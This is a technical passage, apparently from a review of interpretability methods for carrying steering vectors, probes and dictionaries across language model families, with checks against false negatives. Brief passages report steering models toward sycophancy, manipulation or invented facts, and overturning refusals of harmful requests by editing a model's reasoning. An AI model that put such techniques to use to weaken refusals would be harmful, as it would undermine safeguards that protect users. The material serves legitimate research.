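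Other checks are only partly independent. The exclusivity score uses a map that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained separately, but the latents it tests come from the reserved parts. Retraining with new seeds tests whether a latent is stable, but every run still has reserved parts to fill. Ognev and colleagues repeated their SharedSAE measurements on Wikipedia, which was not in the dictionary's training data, and the median correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.72. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on the original corpus, although the encoders had been trained to agree.

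Each design also needs a test on models for which the right answer is known. One could train a crosscoder with reserved parts on two Pythia models that differ only in their seed. The number of interpretable latents in the reserved parts would show how many to expect when two models are trained on the same data. For SharedSAE, one could include a model trained without text on one topic, then check whether latents for that topic still appear as shared.

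### Moving a trait from Llama to Qwen

A shared dictionary can also translate a direction that researchers found by other means. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits. They found vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in Llama, then translated each into Qwen's space.

For each vector v(A), they selected the ten shared latents whose Llama directions had the highest cosine similarity with it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, using the similarities as weights:

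v(B) = [w(1)d(1) + … + w(10)d(10)] / [w(1) + … + w(10)]

Finally, they rescaled the result to the original vector's length. Adding the translated sycophancy vector to Qwen produced much the same excessive agreement and flattery as the original did in Llama. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. But the evil vector made Llama's answers nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative.

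The translation is approximate even before it reaches Qwen. No single latent had a similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors. If the ten latents for sycophancy were perpendicular and equally long, their weighted average would have a similarity of 0.79 with the original vector. They probably overlap, which would lower the figure. Some latents also have little to do with their assigned trait. Those for hallucination mainly concern formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists.

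The evidence for these transfers is a set of example replies, which show that translation can work but not how often. The result would be much stronger if the success rate were measured over many prompts and compared with the rate for vectors built from randomly chosen shared latents.

### Success rates with shared latents

Ognev and colleagues measured success rates in a simpler setting. They chose 12 named latents from SharedSAE and steered each of the four models with that model's own direction for each latent. They generated continuations of 16 prompts. Language models then judged whether the concept was present and whether the text was coherent, without being told which texts had been steered.

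| Strength, relative to the latent's strong natural activity | Increase in share of texts with the concept (percentage points) | Effect on coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16–22 | little change |
| 2 | 30–42 | clear loss |
| 4 | about 50 | text breaks down |

Steering with random latents of the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points. Qwen, Llama and OLMo responded almost identically to each strength. Gemma's texts were judged incoherent even without steering, so its results are weak evidence about coherence.

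Success depended strongly on the kind of latent. Latents for geology and writing in capitals worked in all four models at double strength, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and years in citations never worked at any strength. These latents detect particular tokens, but don't necessarily make the model produce them.

The latents' effects on individual tokens matched less well across models. For a larger set of candidates, the researchers listed the 30 tokens that each latent promoted most in each model. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This measure understates the agreement, since the geology latent promoted English terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Still, a latent can activate on the same text in two models and affect their outputs somewhat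 differently.

### Linear maps between models

Model stitching fits only a matrix M and an offset b so that M h(A) + b is as close as possible to h(B), and it doesn't require a dictionary.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested whether probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer between language models. A probe trained on Pythia 70M worked about as well in Pythia 160M as one trained there. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. SAEs did not transfer without further training, plausibly because an SAE needs thousands of directions to be accurate at once.

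*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a matrix from one model's output vectors for vocabulary entries to another's, which requires no activations, and then uses the matrix to translate steering vectors. In most cases, the translated vectors had effects similar to the originals', both among GPT-2 models and from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter model.

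These successes are all between models of the same family, some of which may share weights, so they are weak evidence that the same vectors would transfer from Llama to Qwen. However, Armstrong and colleagues did use linear maps between families.

Ognev and colleagues tested an early version of the shared dictionary across families, and it reproduced 73%, compared with the 61% for their linear maps. The comparison probably favours the dictionary, because the dictionary used the target model's activations to select latents and set the scale. In a fairer test, they encoded only one model's activations, decoded them into another model with a fixed scale and let that model continue running. This recovered 94% of the predictive performance lost when the activations were replaced with their average, close to the 95% to 97% recovered with the target model's own latents.

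Linear maps did worse at attaching new models. The researchers mapped Gemma 3's activations into Qwen3's space, applied Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back. This reproduced only 69% as much variation as Gemma's own SAE, while a trained encoder and decoder reached 98%. A single linear map loses a good deal of detail, even if it preserves some directions well enough for steering.

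### Offsets, probes and steering vectors

The offset b can cause a translation to fail. A steering vector is usually the difference between two activations, and the offset cancels when we subtract their translations:

[M h(1) + b] − [M h(2) + b] = M [h(1) − h(2)]

A direction should therefore be multiplied by M, without adding b. However, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes finding steering vectors in small models for use in large ones, includes the offset b in its formula. So does the appendix where Jiralerspong and Bricken define their exclusivity score. If they applied the formula as written, every translated latent received the same extra vector. A large offset could hide the latent's own effect and make shared latents seem exclusive. It might also explain why Qwen's output drifted into phrases about "the user" in three of their five printed examples,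 although strong steering can cause repetition by itself.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives a different translation rule for probes than for steering vectors. A steering vector is added to an activation, so it is translated from model A to model B with the forward map, M. A probe w turns an activation of model A into a score. To use it on an activation from model B, one has to translate that activation back into A's space with the matrix of the reverse map, N. This is equivalent to using the probe Nᵀw in B.

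The two rules can give very different directions. Suppose model B has the same two coordinates as model A, except that the first is ten times as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the results is 0.2. A researcher who translated a probe as if it were a steering vector could wrongly conclude that the models represent a concept differently, when they differ only in the scale of the first coordinate.

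The rules agree if the map is a pure rotation, because a rotation doesn't change lengths or angles. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a rotation to carry concept vectors from one model to another. It fits the rotation on some concepts and tests it on others that share no word stems with them, so memorization of the test concepts can't explain a good result. The controls include a random direction and a rotation fitted after shuffling the concept pairs. The receiving model's own vector shows how well steering works without translation.

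## When the method fails in a new family rather than the finding

A researcher who fits a poor map between two models can wrongly conclude that they represent a concept differently. She can make a similar mistake even without a map. If she looks for a known direction in a new family and finds nothing, either the model lacks the direction or her method does not work there. Researchers developed most of these methods on a few families, and when a method fails on an unfamiliar model, it often returns a plausible number instead of an error.

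### Positive controls and matched nulls

A positive control is an effect that the researcher already knows is present in the new model. If her method misses it, a negative result for anything else is uninformative. If she knows of no such effect, she can plant one, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did to check its statistical tests.

A null shows what the method returns when there is nothing to find. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two kinds. A covariance-matched null is a random direction drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, and it tests whether any typical direction would give the same result. A shuffled-label null repeats the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels to test whether the procedure alone produces the result.

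*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a case where the positive controls scored below the null. The test measured how much of a direction's length lies within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content, and the positive controls were moral directions not used to build the subspace. At the template token just before OLMo-3's answer, these controls scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the top 5% of matched random directions scored above 0.557. A low score for the refusal direction at that token would therefore not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

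The cause was the small number of effective dimensions at that token, about 15. Projecting a random direction in D dimensions onto a k-dimensional subspace keeps roughly √(k/D) of its length. For k = 3, that is 0.03 if D is 4,096 but 0.45 if D is 14.7, so at this token almost any direction overlaps with the moral subspace.

A second outcome of the same intervention can also serve as a positive control. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3.1 8B, the effect on refusal was erratic, which made the method look broken. But the same swap changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so the method worked. Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, which left little room for refusal to increase. He calculated that no feasible number of extra prompts would fix this, so he didn't rerun the experiment. His examples all come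 from one research project, and he established each failure on only one or two of four models.

### Reading the middle layers

The logit lens is a quick way to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix W to the residual stream h at that layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent a word along the same direction as the last layer does. Suppose the last layer uses (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", but a middle layer stores "yes" along (0, 1) and later layers rotate it. The lens will then output "no" at that middle layer even though the model is about to answer "yes".

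The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that it gave poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words. Its average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas a similar comparison between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B found a difference of 0.0068 bits.

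Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for these differences between layers. It learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the example above, A would swap the two coordinates and the lens would output "yes". The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens in all the families tested. A lens trained on the original LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

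But the training objective has a drawback. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer where the model is still working on an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues instead proposed the Jacobian lens, which replaces A with the average effect of a small change at one layer on the final residual stream and is not trained to match the answer.

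*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, so finding nothing with it near the start of a model is weak evidence of absence. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the usual way of fitting the lens failed on two models that run the same layers repeatedly. These models needed several lenses with nearer targets. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted the lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma because the published one came from the base model.

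In newer tests, no single lens works best for every purpose. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the raw logit lens to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In all four models, the lens recovered no correct answers in the first 70% to 80% of the layers and many in the last quarter. A small trained network recovered the answers from much earlier layers of Gemma, which Billa takes as evidence that they were present there in a nonlinear form. But on geography questions this network was right 100% of the time, while Gemma answered only 60% correctly. The network must have learned some answers itself, so its success on early layers does not show that Gemma had already computed them.

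Billa also found a drop at the last layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the logit lens got 0.2% of geography answers right and the tuned lens got 57.6%. At the last layer, the logit lens should return the model's own prediction, so the drop cannot come from Qwen's representations. Billa attributes it to a normalization mismatch. This could happen if the software returns the last vector already normalized and the lens normalizes it again.

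The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports no significant change in its results when a tuned lens replaced the logit lens in an exploratory test with 100 prompts.

### Steering strength and vector length

A steering vector that works in one model can be far too weak in another whose activations are larger. What matters is its relative norm:

relative norm = length of the added vector / length of the activation

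Chen and colleagues report a median coordinate of 0.225 in Qwen3.5 27B and 31.2 in Gemma 3 27B, each measured in the token vector that contains the model's peak. As an illustration, if ordinary tokens in each model had 5,000 coordinates of about that size, their vectors would have norms of about 16 in Qwen and 2,200 in Gemma.

| | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an ordinary activation | 16 | 2,200 |
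| Length of the added vector | 8 | 8 |
| Relative norm | 50% | 0.4% |
| Rotation, if the two are perpendicular | 27° | 0.2° |

Pre-norm blocks receive only the direction of the residual stream, so the effect of an added vector on later layers depends on how far it rotates the stream. A researcher who reused the Qwen strength in Gemma would see no effect and might conclude that the vector's direction has no effect in Gemma. To get the same rotation as in Qwen, she would need to add a vector with a norm of about 1,100.

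Steering strength should be set from the median activation length, not the mean. If one token in 100 is a sink with a coordinate of 696,320, the mean rises from 2,200 to at least 9,100, and steering scaled to it would be about four times too strong.

Strong steering can also produce false positives. In an earlier test, adding a harmfulness direction flipped 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's between refusing and complying. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the Llama test and added 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while random directions flipped up to 61% or 83% of the close cases, depending on steering strength. The original Llama result therefore did not replicate, and he did not retest Qwen.

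*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) counts an effect only if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of eight random directions, in the same model and at the same strength. Comparing the effect with zero would be too lenient, because with enough trials even a tiny effect is significantly different from zero, while the spread between random directions stays the same.

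### Outlier coordinates and cosine similarity

One very large coordinate can make unrelated directions look nearly identical. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but they are perpendicular once the first coordinate is removed.

Reblitz-Richardson found this problem in Qwen and Llama but not in OLMo-3. The table shows the largest coordinate's share of the variance, the score that 5% of matched random directions exceed in the moral-subspace test, and the effective number of dimensions before and after standardization. Standardization divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. All measurements use tokens from the text, not the template.

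| Model | Largest coordinate | Matched null | Dimensions, raw | Dimensions, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0.36 | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 0.92 | 1.0 | 39 |

With a null of 0.92, hardly any direction in Qwen could score high enough to clearly exceed it. For cosine similarity between two directions, the null was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. Matching the null to the activations copies the outliers into the null here, although it is normally good practice. The raw figure of 1.0 for Qwen also suggests that other coordinates vary with the largest one, as they do in a massive activation.

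Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is standardization, and his alternative is removing the largest coordinates, but the two can give conflicting results. In the example above, if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others 1, standardization lowers the cosine similarity to 0.5 and removal lowers it to 0. In one of his tests, refusal scored above the controls after standardization (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). When this happens, he recommends measuring at a different token or in a different prompt format.

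Outliers affect only some tokens. At the template token before Llama's answer, standardization lowered the null only from 0.148 to 0.114, so cosine similarities between refusal directions are probably less distorted there than in the text of a request.

### Tools that assume one scale or layout

A dictionary trained on several models can describe one of them badly. Ognev and colleagues trained an ordinary crosscoder on the same four models as SharedSAE. It reproduced 68% to 69% of the variation in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, but only 23.3% in Gemma 3. An SAE trained on Gemma alone reproduced 86.8%, the highest figure for any of the four models, and SharedSAE reproduced 82.1%. The crosscoder's low figure therefore does not show that Gemma's features are unusual or hard to find.

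Gemma's much larger activations are an obvious possible cause. Ognev and colleagues balanced the models' influence for this reason, but SharedSAE differs from a crosscoder in other ways too, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The direction of that effect is also unclear. If a crosscoder minimizes raw squared error, a 10% error adds 100 to the loss for a vector of length 100 but only 1 for a vector of length 10, which should favour the model with larger activations. Training the same crosscoder with and without rescaled inputs would show whether scale is the cause.

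Normalization caused a different error in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson added up what each attention head and feed-forward block contributed to the refusal direction, and the total was 3.05 times the amount actually present. His calculation had left out OLMo-3's output normalization, a step that pre-norm models such as Llama do not have. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. His original check only required a ratio of at least 0.90, so the threefold error passed.

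### Templates, start tokens and depth

Chat templates differ in length, so the same token index can fall in different parts of the prompt. If one model's template adds five tokens after the user's request and another's adds three, the fifth token from the end is part of the template in the first model and part of the request in the second. Reblitz-Richardson chose the position by its role in each model, using the token before the assistant header in OLMo-3, Qwen and Llama, and the end of the prompt in GPT-OSS.

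Start-of-text markers need similar care. Only some tokenizers add one automatically, and a script can add a second by mistake if the template already contains one. Leaving the marker out can hide an effect completely, as it did for massive activations in three Gemma models. Even with the marker, the first few tokens are unusual. The standard code for the Jacobian lens skips the first 16 positions of each text because they act as attention sinks.

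The right layer to measure also varies between families. At layer 16, Llama's refusals appeared easy to switch on and hard to switch off, unlike OLMo-3's. On Reblitz-Richardson's measure of this asymmetry, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo-3 −0.20. At layer 12 the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, so the gap shrank from about 1.0 to 0.26. Most of the apparent difference between the families came from measuring Llama at too late a layer. Llama's refusals seem to be determined before layer 16, and removing harmful content after that point has little effect.

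### How reliably steering works

How well steering works depends heavily on the concept, even within one model. Billa built 24 pairs of contrasting answers, such as two continents, and steered towards one answer in each pair. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best continent vector raised the probability of the target word by 77 percentage points, while vectors for odd and even numbers typically raised it by less than one point. In the Pythia family, steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion.

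Across five models, steering worked better for concepts whose correct answer the logit lens decoded more often at its best layer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Lens scores from Gemma predicted steering success in Qwen (0.85) and Llama (0.88) almost as well, so much of the difficulty depends on the concept rather than the model family. Concepts that scored near zero on both measures inflate these correlations. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma and Pythia but stayed above 0.8 in the larger Qwen and Llama models.

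Whether steering works can depend on the layer. Researchers often steer at the middle layer, but this had no effect when Billa tried to replace London with Paris in Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B. Steering worked at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo. The table shows the steering effect he measured in Gemma at the layer chosen with each of the two lenses, as a percentage of the effect at the best layer.

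| Task | Layer chosen by logit lens | Layer chosen by tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences | 100% | 47% |
| Word forms | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The tuned lens better predicts a model's final output, but it led to a poor choice of layer for three of the five tasks. The results for analogies and word forms are the least certain because Billa computed those directions from only three and four target prompts, respectively.

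Which steering direction works also depends on the type of edit. *MicroLens* (2026) tested directions from the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in Gemma 3 4B. For making the model say a chosen word, the logit lens direction succeeded on every item at its best layer (7 to 9, depending on the task), while the Jacobian direction succeeded on at most 7% at the same layers. For swapping one fact for another, the Jacobian direction worked better, and the logit lens direction succeeded in only 2% and 16% of cases in two comparisons. A researcher who tried only the wrong direction for an edit could easily conclude that Gemma cannot be steered.

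Prompts affect other interventions as well. Reblitz-Richardson edited GPT-OSS's reasoning to include arguments that a harmful request was acceptable. In a first test, none of seven refusals changed. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%, though it looked as if the model's decision was fixed. He also tested a series of arguments graded by strength. The strongest changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten when he repeated the test.

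### Checks before calling a finding family-specific

The cheapest checks come first, and each later one depends on those before it.

1. Reproduce the published result on the original model with the same code. If this fails, the problem is not the new family.
2. Confirm that the new model shows the behaviour on the chosen prompts, at a rate that can still rise or fall.
3. Use the model's own template and start marker, print the tokens, and choose the position by its role.
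4. Check the tool against the model. A logit lens at the last layer should match the model's output, and the contributions of all components should add up to between 90% and 110% of the total.
5. Measure typical vector lengths and look for outlier coordinates at the chosen position. Standardize if necessary, and express steering strength as a share of the median length.
6. Run a positive control and a matched null at that position. If the control does not clearly exceed the null, change the position or the method before testing anything else.
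7. Repeat the test over a range of layers and strengths, with random directions of the same length for comparison.
8. Calculate the smallest effect that the test could have detected. If the effect in the original model was smaller than that, the result is inconclusive.
9. Test other models from the new family, and other seeds where the developer has released them. A negative result in one checkpoint supports a claim about that checkpoint only.
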